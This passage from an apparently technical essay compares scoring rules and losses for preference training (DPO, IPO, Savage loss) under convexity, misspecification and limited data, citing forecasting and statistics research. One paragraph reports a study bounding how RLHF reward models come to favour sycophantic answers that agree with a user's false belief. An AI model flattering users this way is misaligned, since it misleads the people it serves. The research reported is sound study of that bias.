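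Early in training, margins are near zero and the multiplier hardly varies. Between z = −1 and z = 1 it stays within about 20% of its peak, so a doubled Savage loss and the DPO loss give nearly the same gradients. The left tail matters only once some margins have fallen far below zero. With β = 0.1, a DPO-trained model reaches p = 0.01 on a pair only after the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one have fallen by a factor of e^46, or about 10^20, from their level in the reference model. A drop that large is possible for responses of several hundred tokens.

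### Outliers and confident mistakes

The gap at p = 0.01 can be an argument in favour of either rule. In this case, the model gave the first response a 1 per cent chance of being preferred, and the annotator preferred it.

The forecast may be right, and the label may be one of the rare exceptions it allows for. If η is 0.01, neither rule moves the margin on average. Out of 100 labels, one pulls the margin up with a strength of 0.99 under the logarithmic rule, and the other 99 pull it down with a strength of 0.01 each. The Brier pulls also balance, at 0.0196 against 99 times 0.0002. A strong response to a surprising label is therefore not an error in itself, but it makes the balance depend on a few labels. If the surprising label was an annotator's mistake, it has about 50 times as much influence under the logarithmic rule as under the Brier rule, so on this reading the Brier rule sensibly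 gives outliers little weight.

The forecast may also be badly wrong. If η is 0.9 and p is 0.01, the average pull, (η − p) · w(p) · p(1 − p), is 0.89 under the logarithmic rule and 0.018 under the Brier rule, so the Brier rule applies almost no correction to the model's worst error. If the pair had its own freely adjustable margin and every annotator preferred the first response, gradient descent in small steps would need about ten times as many steps under the Brier rule to raise p from 0.01 to 0.5. Doubling the Brier loss reduces the ratio to about five.

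The forecast and the label are the same in both cases, so any loss that depends only on the margin has the same value in both. Which rule does better depends on how often surprising labels are wrong and how often confident forecasts are wrong.

The exponential loss reacts even more strongly. Its pull grows without limit as the margin falls. At a margin of −10 it is about 74, while the logarithmic pull is just under 1. Buja and colleagues suspect that boosting algorithms, which minimise this loss, succeed in spite of it. They think the loss does little harm when a flexible model only has to classify, but is no better than the logarithmic loss for fitting linear models.

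### Convexity and canonical links

The Savage loss, unlike DPO's, is not convex in the margin. A loss is convex if its pull never strengthens as the margin rises. DPO's logarithmic pull, 1 − p, only weakens, but the Savage loss's Brier pull strengthens until the margin reaches −0.69, where it peaks at 0.30.

The cause is a mismatch between the rule and the link. Buja and colleagues show that each strictly proper rule has a canonical link ψ, unique up to shifting and rescaling, whose slope equals the rule's weight, ψ′(p) = w(p). With this link, the weight and the slope of the inverse link cancel, so the pull is 1 − p for every rule. Since p rises with the margin, the pull weakens as the margin grows, which makes the loss convex.

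Integrating 1/(p(1 − p)) gives the log-odds, so the logistic link is canonical for the logarithmic rule. Integrating 2 gives IPO's link, 2p − 1, up to a constant. DPO and IPO therefore each combine a rule with its canonical link, while the Savage loss combines IPO's rule with DPO's link.

A canonical link guarantees that a loss is convex, but some losses, such as the exponential loss, are convex without one. For beta-family rules with a logistic link, rescaled or not, Buja and colleagues find that the loss is convex exactly when both exponents a and b lie between −1 and 0. The logarithmic rule is at the edge of that range, and every other symmetric rule in the range puts even more weight on probabilities near 0 and 1.

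The same difficulty arises outside this family. A convex curve that slopes downwards anywhere must rise without limit to the left. The logistic link maps probabilities onto the whole number line, so every convex loss with that link has an unbounded penalty. A developer who keeps DPO's link must give up either convexity or a bounded penalty for confident mistakes.

This choice applies to IPO too, even though IPO is convex and uses the Brier rule, whose penalty is bounded. The bound holds only while the margin corresponds to a probability. Below a margin of −1, the squared loss keeps rising and its pull, 2(1 − z), grows without limit, whereas DPO's never exceeds 1. IPO is therefore more sensitive than DPO to outliers with very negative margins. Buja and colleagues note that the linear link often produces estimates outside 0 to 1, and suggest that squared error would make more sense with a link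 such as the logistic, even though the combination isn't convex.

For models that are linear in their parameters, Buja and colleagues find that a non-convex combination can make the fit unstable when forecasts are more extreme than the truth, but that the same mathematical term steadies the fit when forecasts are too close to the middle. For the Savage loss, the expected loss on a single pair is convex everywhere between p = 0.5 and p = η. Direct preference training starts at 0.5, on the favourable side, but may not stay there. Buja and colleagues warn against relying on this pattern in general and suggest shrinking the model's coefficients to encourage it.

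Convexity in the margin guarantees little for deep networks, and Zhou and colleagues argue that preference optimisation can do without it. The more practical objection to the Savage loss is that its gradient is small on confident mistakes.

### The dispute over the logarithmic rule in forecasting

Forecasters have argued for decades about whether a scoring rule should punish confident mistakes as heavily as the logarithmic rule does. Under that rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens incurs an infinite loss, which no later success can offset. The economist Reinhard Selten objected to this hypersensitivity in 1998. He also proposed a requirement called neutrality, which Bickel describes in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (2007). Under neutrality, stating a probability of r when the true probability is p must raise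 the expected loss by as much as stating p when the truth is r. Only the quadratic rule (the Brier rule in another form) satisfies this requirement. Under the logarithmic rule, stating 0.9 when the truth is 0.7 raises the expected loss by 0.154, while stating 0.7 when the truth is 0.9 raises it by 0.116.

The objection about infinite losses is weaker in preference training because the logistic curve never reaches 0 or 1. For very negative margins, the logarithmic loss grows only in proportion to the size of the margin, and is about 10 at z = −10. A few badly forecast pairs may still dominate the average.

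One of the two main arguments for the logarithmic rule is locality, but *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* points out that locality does not single out one rule in binary problems. When there are more than two possible outcomes, the logarithmic rule is the only proper rule that is local, meaning that its score depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Under the other rules, the score also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the outcomes that did not occur. A preference pair has only two outcomes, so the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, and every rule is local.

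The other argument still holds when there are only two outcomes. The total logarithmic loss is minus the log-likelihood of the labels, so comparing two forecasters by their logarithmic scores is the same as comparing the probability each assigned to the observed labels. Bickel, citing Robert Winkler, notes that no other rule is consistent with the likelihood principle or with the Bayesian method of updating the weights given to different experts. This is a strong reason to use the logarithmic rule when one of the candidate models is true and the labels are correct, but a weaker one when every candidate is wrong or some labels are incorrect.

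Bickel compared the rules by simulating groups of 10 to 200 people who assigned probabilities to between two and eight possible answers, and by using five years of a Stanford midterm exam in which 1,030 students gave a probability to each of four answers on 15 questions. Rankings by total exam score hardly depended on the rule, with a rank correlation of 0.991 between the quadratic and logarithmic rules. Rankings on individual questions could still change a lot. On one question, a tenth of the students would have lost at least 21 per cent in rank under the quadratic rule. Under that rule, a student could also score lower than a classmate despite giving the right answer a higher probability. Bickel concluded that the logarithmic rule is better when rankings matter.

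That conclusion is based on questions with more than two answers. Bickel shows that when there are only two, all three rules rank people identically on any single question, because each score improves with the probability given to the actual outcome. Machete (2011) complained that Bickel found different rankings "but failed to see why", and recalled Savage's advice that any criterion for choosing between rules must come from the ways real forecasters fall short of the ideal. Bickel did offer a reason, the lack of locality, but it cannot explain disagreements over yes-or-no events.

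Those disagreements arise when scores are averaged over several events, and the weight function accounts for them. Suppose two models forecast the same ten preference labels. Model A gives the preferred response a probability of 0.95 on nine pairs and 0.01 on the tenth, while Model B gives it 0.65 every time. A's one confident mistake gives it the higher average logarithmic loss, 0.51 compared with 0.43 for B. But A has the lower average Brier loss, 0.10 compared with 0.12 for B.

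In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers (2013) found a similar reversal among real forecasters. They used several rules to rank ten people who had all forecast the same 21 yes-or-no world events on a public website. The rank correlation between the Brier and logarithmic rules was only 0.15. The person who ranked third under the Brier rule had made extreme forecasts that were sometimes wrong, and came last under the logarithmic rule. Four others moved four places.

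Ten people and 21 events are a small sample to generalise from, but the same paper also compared 624 forecasters with their group's average forecast. Under the Brier rule, the average scored better than 519 of them, or 83 per cent. Under a beta rule with a = 0.4 and b = 3.45, which penalises failures to foresee change most heavily, it scored better than only 333, or 53 per cent. Whenever a and b were equal, as they are in the Brier and logarithmic rules, the average scored better than just above 80 per cent of the forecasters.

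The larger reversal therefore came from an asymmetric rule, which preference training cannot use. Symmetric rules tend to produce similar rankings in broad comparisons, and the exceptions involve forecasters who are sometimes confidently wrong. All of these studies score forecasts that people had already made. A training loss influences the forecasts, so similar rankings would not show that models trained with different rules turn out alike.

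Gradient descent minimises the average loss, so Bickel's further argument for the logarithmic rule, which concerns risk aversion, doesn't apply to training. People who dislike risk adjust their forecasts to avoid very bad scores, and in most of the cases Bickel examined, they did so least under the logarithmic rule.

### Weighting regions and weighting outcomes

A developer can make some errors count more and keep the rule proper by changing the weight function w(p), but not by attaching different weights to different outcomes. The weight function multiplies the slopes of S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) by the same amount at each p, so they still balance at p = η.

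Class weighting, a common technique in machine learning, multiplies the whole loss by one constant when the outcome is 1 and by another when it is 0. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* works out the consequence for the logarithmic loss. If the constants are k₁ and k₀, the best report is no longer η but

k₁η / [k₁η + k₀(1 − η)].

The order of the responses in a preference pair is arbitrary, so a developer has no reason to weight "first" and "second" differently. But weighting by a property of the responses, such as length, can cause the same distortion. Suppose a developer believes that annotators overrate long answers and doubles the loss whenever the shorter response won. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer the longer response in a pair, the model learns a probability of 0.7/(0.7 + 2 × 0.3), or 0.54, that it wins. If 60 per cent prefer it, the model learns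 0.43 and ranks the shorter response first. The developer may want this correction, but it means the model will not learn the annotators' actual preferences, even with unlimited data.

Weights that depend only on the prompt or the pair of responses, and not on which response won, do not have this effect. For example, doubling the loss on every medical question does not change the infinite-data optimum for any pair.

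A weight based on the model's own forecast can shift the optimum. Multiplying the logarithmic loss by 1 − p, for example, reduces the influence of pairs that the model already gets right, but it also alters the two slopes by different amounts. For a pair with η = 0.7, the best report falls to about 0.62. To keep the optimum, the developer has to apply the factor to the gradient instead of the loss, and the factor has to be the same whichever response the annotator chose. The multiplier 2p(1 − p), which turns DPO's gradient into that of the Savage loss, meets both conditions.

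## When the model cannot fit every preference

A scoring rule's weight function affects the result only if some of the model's forecasts differ from the true preference probabilities. A misspecified model can't match all of those probabilities under any setting of its parameters, so some error remains however many labels the developer collects. The scoring rule determines which pairs that error affects.

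### The closest attainable forecast

Halbert White analysed this situation for maximum likelihood in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (*Econometrica*, 1982). Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) sketch the argument. As data accumulate, the average log-likelihood approaches a constant minus the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's, so the fitted parameter approaches the value with the smallest divergence. Econometricians call this limit the pseudo-true parameter, because it brings the model as close as possible to the true distribution without matching it.

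The same argument holds for any strictly proper rule, with that rule's excess loss in place of the KL divergence. For the Brier rule, this is (p − η)². If the model can reach η on every pair, every rule's excess loss is zero at the same parameter. Otherwise, the rules measure distance from η differently and generally have different pseudo-true parameters.

For example, suppose a reward model scores each response as θ times the number of sources it cites, where θ is the model's only adjustable parameter. In half the pairs, the first response cites one more source than the second, so the margin between their rewards is θ. In the other half, it cites three more, so the margin is 3θ. Annotators prefer the first response with probability 0.8 in both halves. A forecast of 0.8 needs a margin of 1.386, so the first half needs θ = 1.386 and the second needs θ = 0.462.

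Under the logarithmic rule with the logistic link, the slope of the expected loss is p − η for each unit of margin. The optimum therefore satisfies

[σ(θ) − 0.8] + 3[σ(3θ) − 0.8] = 0.

The factor of 3 appears because a change in θ moves the larger margin three times as fast. At θ = 0.585 the two terms are −0.158 and 0.158. The Brier rule with the same link also multiplies each bracket by 2p(1 − p), so the terms balance at about θ = 0.74 instead. The table adds two more rules, and every rule in it uses the logistic link.

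| Rule | θ | Forecast at margin θ | Forecast at margin 3θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, rescaled | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Logarithmic | 0.585 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Brier | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Spherical | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

The solutions fall in this order because a rule that puts more weight on probabilities near 1 penalises overshooting more heavily on the pairs with the larger margin, which makes θ smaller. Each solution is best by its own measure. The average excess logarithmic loss is 0.035 at the logarithmic solution and 0.042 at the Brier solution, while the average excess Brier loss is 0.0138 and 0.0128 respectively. On the second kind of pair, the logarithmic solution gives a margin of 1.76 and the Brier solution gives 2.21. In a direct method with β = 0.1, the Brier-trained model therefore ends with odds about a hundred times higher on those pairs than the model trained with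 the logarithmic rule.

Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2015), in *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification*, ran this comparison on simulated data. In one case the true probability was σ(√x), with x spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the model could only output σ(θx). With a million observations, θ was 0.39 under the exponential (boosting) rule, 0.43 under the logarithmic, 0.57 under the Brier and 0.65 under the spherical. This order matches the table, but it doesn't always hold. In another case, with a cubic term in the true probability, the order reversed, and θ fell from 0.68 under the exponential rule to 0.45 under the spherical. For some decision thresholds, replacing the logarithmic rule with another symmetric rule changed the decision in at least 15 per cent of cases.

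They also prove that certain symmetry conditions can make the choice of rule irrelevant. Preference data automatically have the basic symmetry, since swapping two responses reverses their difference and turns η into 1 − η. But this symmetry alone is not enough, because the θ example has it too and its rules disagree. The proof compares the logarithmic rule with an asymmetric one that, on symmetric data, averages to half the logarithmic rule. In the simulation where the Brier rule also agreed, the fitted forecasts stayed between about 0.37 and 0.63, where the two rules' weights are nearly proportional. Agreement is therefore most likely when forecasts stay close to one half.

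Misspecification also affects comparisons between finished models. Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, shows that every suitable loss ranks two forecasters alike if both models are correct, neither has estimation error, and one forecaster knows everything the other knows. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking may depend on the loss. Patton concludes that whoever commissions a forecast should announce the exact loss that will be used to grade it. For training, Elliott and colleagues similarly advise fitting the model with the rule that will later be used to evaluate it.

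### Why real preferences do not fit

A reward model's margins always sum to zero around a cycle of any three responses, but the log-odds of real preferences need not. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer B to A, 70 per cent prefer B to C, and 95 per cent prefer A to C. The majority preferences are consistent, ranking B first, A second and C third. But the log-odds are −0.41 for A over B, 0.85 for B over C and −2.94 for C over A. Because these sum to −2.50 rather than zero, no reward function with the logistic link can reproduce all three percentages.

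Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, build a measure of misspecification from this sum. Let g(A, B) be the log-odds that annotators prefer A to B. The curl of a triple is

curl(A, B, C) = g(A, B) + g(B, C) + g(C, A),

and the triangle-curl, written I here, is the average of its square over random prompts and triples of responses. The three responses to a prompt come independently from the distribution that supplies the comparisons. Wills and colleagues prove that I is zero exactly when the preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model, apart from pairs that never occur. They assume that the log-odds are finite, which rules out unanimous pairs.

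Mixed groups of annotators easily produce curl, even when each annotator fits Bradley-Terry perfectly. Suppose half the annotators follow a Bradley-Terry model with rewards of 2, 0 and −2 for A, B and C, and the other half choose at random. In the pooled data, 69 per cent prefer A to B and 69 per cent prefer B to C. Bradley-Terry then predicts that 83 per cent prefer A to C, but the actual figure is 74 per cent. Randomly flipped labels cause misspecification in the same way.

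Annotators who disagree about the order can cause a worse problem. If one ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A, a cycle known as Condorcet's paradox. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward function can agree with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no such cycle. This requirement is weaker than zero curl because it depends only on the sign of each margin, and the B, A, C example meets it. For the three-way cycle, the logarithmic loss is lowest when all three responses have the same reward.

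A better representation of the responses does not remove a cycle in the preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) studies reward models that receive each response only as an embedding, a list of numbers summarising it. If the pooled preferences contain a clear cycle, the embedded data will contain it too, unless the embedding is inaccurate enough to obscure it.

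### How much loss the curl causes

Wills and colleagues give an upper bound on the smallest excess logarithmic loss that any reward function in a given class can achieve. The bound is the sum of a capacity term and I/24, which depends only on the annotators. The capacity term is one eighth of the mean squared gap between the model's margins and those of the reward function that comes closest to the true log-odds. For the type of network they study, this term shrinks towards zero as the network grows.

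The lower bound is δ²I/6, where every true and predicted probability lies between δ and 1 − δ. If I is positive, making the network larger cannot reduce the loss below this bound. A larger network can fit a more complicated reward function, but it still outputs one number per response. Wills and colleagues extend the upper bound to finite samples by adding a term for sampling error.

The B, A, C example shows how tight the bounds are. If the three responses are equally likely, I is 1.39, because the curl is zero whenever a triple repeats a response. The upper bound is then 0.058 and the lower bound, with δ close to 0.05, is 0.0006. The actual minimum is about 0.031. The lower bound proves that the floor exists but is a poor estimate of its height, mainly because δ² is tiny whenever some pairs are nearly unanimous.

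These bounds cover only the logarithmic loss, but the zero-curl test also works for other losses. Applying it to a loss's infinite-data optimum shows whether a reward function can reproduce that optimum. Under IPO's linear link, the three margins in the example are −0.2, 0.4 and −0.9. They sum to −0.7 rather than zero, so these preferences are misspecified for IPO as well.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, bound how much misspecification can affect a reward model's tendency to favour responses that agree with a user's false belief. If the preferences follow Bradley-Terry, the reward favours agreement exactly when the average log-odds of agreeing responses against correcting ones are positive. Under misspecification, the reward gap can fall below those average log-odds by up to ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the average error in the forecasts for such pairs.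 With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, this maximum shortfall is 0.22, the log-odds of a 55 per cent preference. The reward model is certain to pick up an annotator bias stronger than this, but might not pick up a weaker one. Their proof uses the logistic link, but they note that it works for other links whose inverse is well behaved.

### What the fitted rewards mean

When no reward function reproduces the preferences, a model trained to the optimum under the logarithmic loss still predicts the correct total number of wins for each response, provided it can adjust each response's reward separately. Raising A's reward raises A's margin in every comparison that involves A. Each of those comparisons contributes p − η to the slope of the loss, where p is the predicted probability that A wins and η is the actual probability. At the optimum these contributions sum to zero, so A's predicted wins equal its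 actual wins, whichever pairs the developer chose to compare.

The squared loss has the same property because it combines a scoring rule with its canonical link, which makes its slope proportional to p − η. Since p is a linear function of the rewards, the equations can be solved directly, giving the average win rate that Azar and colleagues found for IPO. With the loss written as (1 − z)², a response's reward is twice its average win rate, up to a constant. As Tang and colleagues point out, this result needs no assumption about the annotators' preferences, whereas the logarithmic loss recovers a true underlying reward only if the preferences follow Bradley-Terry.

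The squared-loss result requires both responses in each pair to be drawn independently from the same distribution, so that every response is compared against the same opponents. Under that assumption, the logarithmic loss also ranks responses by average win rate, because a response's predicted wins against a fixed set of opponents rise with its reward. The two losses therefore produce the same order and differ only in the spacing between rewards. Voting theorists call this ranking the Borda count.

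In the B, A, C example, with all pairs equally common, A's win probabilities add up to 0.40 + 0.95 = 1.35 and B's to 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30. Both losses therefore rank A above B, by 0.08 for the logarithmic loss and 0.03 for the squared loss, even though 60 per cent of annotators prefer B to A. The logarithmic loss is ranking-consistent, but this guarantees the right sign for each margin only if the model can set every margin freely.

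The Savage loss, which combines the Brier rule with the logistic link, ranks B above A by 0.10. The logistic link is not canonical for the Brier rule, so the loss does not match win totals. The extra factor of 2p(1 − p) reduces the influence of A's lopsided win over C, so the close contest between A and B counts for relatively more. A developer can therefore change which response the reward model ranks first by changing only the scoring rule, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The Savage ranking is preferable if the aim is to respect majorities, while the logarithmic ranking is preferable if the aim is to find the response that does best against a typical alternative. The example does not show that the Savage loss respects majorities in general.

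Many datasets do not draw both responses from one distribution. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the distribution of winners and losers. It proves that minimising the logarithmic loss also minimises the KL divergence between true and predicted preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. When the model cannot fit every preference, collecting more comparisons of one kind therefore changes which model minimises the loss, as well as how precisely that model is estimated.

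They also identify a case in which Bradley-Terry holds by construction. If one process generates the winning response and another independently generates the losing one, a response's true reward is the log of the ratio of its probabilities under the two processes. This describes synthetic data in which a strong model writes every preferred response and a weak model writes every rejected one. Given a flexible enough model, all strictly proper rules with the logistic link should then lead to the same reward. That reward measures how typical a response is of the strong model, which is not necessarily how good it is.

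### When the language model is the bottleneck

Direct methods can also be misspecified even if annotators follow Bradley-Terry exactly, because the rewards must equal β times a log-probability ratio, and a language model with finitely many parameters can't produce every combination of ratios. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO then finds the attainable reward function closest to the true one, measured by KL divergence weighted by the comparison counts.

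Their example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The reference model produces all three equally often. The trained model has one parameter, t, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^t, e^(−t) and 1. It can therefore raise the probability of the first response relative to the third only by lowering that of the second, which is the best of the three. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO makes t positive. The model then produces the first response more often than the second, and its average true reward falls below the reference model's, from 1 to about 0.85 when β = 1.

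Changing the loss would not necessarily help. For any margin loss f, the slope of the expected loss at a margin of zero is (2η − 1)f′(0), so at the reference model the direction of improvement is the same for all the losses, up to scale. With one parameter and a convex loss, this direction also determines the sign of the final t. If the other two pairs are equally common, the logistic, exponential, squared, truncated quadratic and hinge losses all move t the wrong way once comparisons of the first and third responses outnumber each of the others by more than about 3.6 to 1. The choice of loss affects only how far t moves, but a different mix of comparisons would correct the direction.

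Two-stage RLHF would also fix it if its reward model is accurate. Its last stage weights responses by how often the language model produces them, so the comparison counts don't matter. In the example, the slope of the average reward with respect to t is (1 − 2)/3, so the model correctly lowers t. The equivalence that Tang and colleagues proved between direct training and RLHF therefore depends on the language model being able to represent any distribution.

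Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which keeps the logarithmic loss and the logistic link. It adds an adjustable offset to each training response's reward and penalises offsets that would change the RLHF solution. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. The model answered 25.4 per cent correctly before training, 27.1 per cent after DPO, 31.7 per cent after IPO and 39.3 per cent after AuxDPO. Here, relaxing the constraint on rewards helped more than switching from DPO to IPO, which changes both the rule and the link. However, Gopalan and colleagues were testing their own method, and IPO did better than AuxDPO in one of their tests with a smaller Llama model.

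### Comparing losses for limited models

The theorems of Wills, Gopalan, Pukdee and their colleagues concern only the logistic loss. They show that misspecification matters, but not whether another loss would handle it better. Elliott and colleagues compare scoring rules with the link held fixed, but in single-parameter models unrelated to language.

*Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) compares losses for preference models of limited capacity. It begins with a negative result that applies to all the standard losses. Two responses may be so nearly synonymous that every model in the class gives them a margin between −0.01 and 0.01. A model that gives them a margin of zero then has a logarithmic loss within 0.005 of the best attainable, but it may still rank the pair wrongly. As the responses become more alike, the gap in loss approaches zero but the ranking error does not. A small excess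 loss therefore can't guarantee a small ranking error for such a class in general.

The proof puts all the data on one pair of near-synonyms, where a wrong ranking does little harm. It therefore rules out a worst-case guarantee, but it doesn't show that DPO often ranks important pairs wrongly. Mohri and Zhong restore a guarantee by requiring the preferred response to win by a minimum margin, which they make smaller for responses with similar meanings.

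A model of limited capacity cannot always meet that requirement, and they analyse how the resulting ranking error depends on the loss. They conclude that the squared loss and a cubic version of the hinge loss have better guarantees than the logistic loss. These two losses rise faster on pairs that the model gets badly wrong, which also makes them more sensitive to outliers. The comparison is between upper bounds on ranking error, so a loss with a better bound need not produce a better model. It also doesn't cover how well each loss recovers η, since the hinge family is designed to get the order right.

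## Learning from a limited number of comparisons

A model that can represent every true preference probability still has to estimate those probabilities from labels. The choice of scoring rule has no effect on the estimates if each pair has its own freely adjustable margin, as in the earlier example with ten annotators. If a fraction p̂ of the annotators choose the first response, the average loss on the pair is

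p̂ · S(p, 1) + (1 − p̂) · S(p, 0).

This is the expected loss L(p; p̂), with the observed frequency in place of η. Its only minimum under a strictly proper rule is at p = p̂, so every such rule returns the observed frequency, whether the pair has three labels or three million. The sampling error is also the same. With η = 0.8 and ten labels, the standard error is 0.13 under every rule. (With a single label the frequency is 0 or 1, which causes problems of its own.)

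Statisticians call a model saturated if it has enough freedom to match every observed frequency exactly. A reward model is saturated if annotators compare only A with B and B with C, because it can set the two reward margins independently. If they also compare A with C, it is no longer saturated, because the third margin must equal the sum of the other two. Suppose that in each of the three pairs, seven of ten annotators prefer the response that comes first in the alphabet. No Bradley-Terry rewards match all three frequencies, although the annotators may follow Bradley-Terry exactly and differ from it here only by chance. The logarithmic loss puts A 0.58 ahead of B and B 0.58 ahead of C, while the Savage loss makes both margins 0.60.

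A penalty or early stopping can make the rules produce different fitted probabilities even on a single pair. With p̂ = 0.7, the logistic link and a penalty of 0.05z², the fitted probability is 0.642 under the logarithmic rule and 0.608 under the Brier rule. Most of this gap comes from the scale of the losses, since doubling the Brier loss raises the Brier probability to 0.638.

### The variance of an estimate

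When pairs share parameters, the rules differ in how precisely they estimate those parameters. Dawid, Musio and Ventura (2014), in *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference*, give the large-sample variance for any proper rule. For a correctly specified model with one parameter θ and n labels, it is

variance of the estimate ≈ J / (nK²).

J is the average squared slope of a single label's loss with respect to θ, and K is the average curvature of that loss, both taken at the true θ. With several parameters, J and K are matrices and the formula puts J between two copies of the inverse of K, so statisticians call it the sandwich formula.

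At the true θ, the slopes average zero over an unlimited number of labels, but over n labels their average differs from zero by about √(J/n), so the minimum of the sample loss is slightly off the true value. This shift is smaller when the loss curves more sharply, which is why K appears in the formula's denominator. Multiplying the loss by a constant changes J and K² by the same factor, so the scale of the loss does not affect the variance.

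For a preference loss with weight function w(p), the two quantities are

J = average of w(p)² · p(1 − p) · (dp/dθ)² and K = average of w(p) · (dp/dθ)².

With the logarithmic weight, 1/(p(1 − p)), J and K both equal the Fisher information I, which is the average of (dp/dθ)²/(p(1 − p)). The variance becomes 1/(nI). This is the Cramér-Rao bound, the lowest variance an unbiased estimator can have. Minimising the logarithmic loss is maximum likelihood estimation, which reaches this bound in large samples.

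No other scoring rule can do better, because the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives K² ≤ J · I, so J/K² ≥ 1/I. The two sides are equal only if w(p) is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)) on the pairs in the data. A label with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The logarithmic rule therefore weights each error in inverse proportion to the variance of the label, while the Brier rule weights all errors equally. This argument holds for any link if the model is correct.

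### What the Brier rule costs

The earlier reward model, which scores a response as θ times the number of sources it cites, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose now that the model is correct and the true θ is 1. Half the pairs have a margin of θ and half have a margin of 3θ, so the true preference probabilities are 0.73 and 0.95.

With the logistic link, dp/dθ is p(1 − p) for the first kind of pair and 3p(1 − p) for the other. Since p(1 − p) is 0.1966 and 0.0452 respectively, the Fisher information is ½(0.1966 + 9 × 0.0452) = 0.302, and the variance under the logarithmic rule is 3.32/n. For the Brier rule, J is 0.00422 and K is 0.0285 (omitting the constant factor of 2 in its weight), so the variance is 5.18/n, which is 1.56 times as large. The table adds two other rules with the same link.

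| Rule | Variance relative to logarithmic | Labels needed to match 1,000 under logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1 | 1,000 |
| Exponential, rescaled | 1.09 | 1,090 |
| Brier | 1.56 | 1,560 |
| Spherical | 2.00 | 2,000 |

The pairs with margin 3θ are more informative, because a small change in θ moves their margin three times as far and their labels are less noisy. They supply about two thirds of the Fisher information but only a third of the curvature K under the Brier rule, so the Brier estimate relies mainly on the noisier pairs.

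The gap depends strongly on how extreme the probabilities are. If the true θ is 0.3, the probabilities are 0.57 and 0.71, and the Brier rule's variance is only 0.4 per cent higher. At θ = 0.5 it is 4 per cent higher. The gap also narrows when θ is large, to 20 per cent at θ = 2, because annotators then agree on almost every pair with the larger margin and those labels carry little information under any rule. The gap disappears if every pair has the same preference probability, because the weight is then constant.

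In this example, a developer who uses the Brier rule has to collect 56 per cent more labels to get equally close to the value the estimates approach. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, a 2025 paper on weather-style forecasts, calls the choice of strictly proper rule "largely insignificant" for a well-specified model, which is true of that value but not of the number of labels needed.

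Whether those extra labels would noticeably improve the final language model is another matter. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove an upper limit on the reward gained from M comparisons, however the developer fits the reward model. In their setting, each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation s, and a fraction q of all responses are relevant to a given prompt. If the KL budget is K₀, the average gain is at most

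s · √(2 · min{K₀, log(1 + 2qM)}).

When data are the binding constraint, increasing the number of comparisons from 100,000 to 156,000 raises this limit by less than 3 per cent, whether q is 0.01 or 1. Aouad and colleagues also trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The gains closely followed the square-root-of-logarithm form. If an inefficient scoring rule acts like a modest loss of labels, its effect on the final reward could easily be too small to notice.

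A developer may also accept higher variance in return for robustness. In one simulation by Dawid and colleagues, about 5 per cent of 30 measurements came from a much wider distribution than the rest. A nominal 95 per cent confidence region based on the likelihood contained the true parameters only 36 per cent of the time, while one based on a scoring rule related to the Brier score contained them 94 per cent of the time. A preference label has only two possible values, so it cannot be an outlier the way a measurement can.

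### When annotators nearly always agree

The variance formula describes large samples near the true parameter. Finite-sample results from research on decision-making also favour the logarithmic loss when outcomes are nearly certain. Foster and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient First-Order Contextual Bandits*, study a learner that predicts the loss from each available option and then chooses the option with the lowest prediction. The learner's regret is the difference between its average loss and L*, the lowest achievable average loss.

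Fitting the predictions by squared error guarantees a regret of order √(C/n), where C depends on the number of options and candidate prediction functions. With the logarithmic loss, the guarantee is of order

√(L* · C/n) + C/n.

The two guarantees shrink at the same rate if L* is sizeable. If L* is close to zero, the logarithmic guarantee shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n, so a hundred times as much data reduces it by a factor of 100 instead of 10.

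The proof first bounds regret by about twice the average prediction error on the options involved. The usual argument bounds this error by the square root of the average squared error, which gives a rate of 1/√n even if the costs are tiny. Foster and Krishnamurthy instead divide the squared error by the size of the costs, using (f − f*)²/(f + f*), where f is the predicted cost and f* the true one. The KL divergence bounds this ratio, and minimising the logarithmic loss keeps the KL divergence small.

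An upper bound could be looser for squared error merely because nobody has found a better proof. Foster and Krishnamurthy rule this out with a counterexample, which Wang, Kallus and Sun (2024), in *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning*, simplify. With 10,000 examples, it has these features:

- In the common situation, option 1 has an expected cost of 0.0000125 and option 2 always costs 0.00125.
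- In the rare situation, which has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring each time, option 1 costs 0 or 1 with equal probability and option 2 always costs 0.5.
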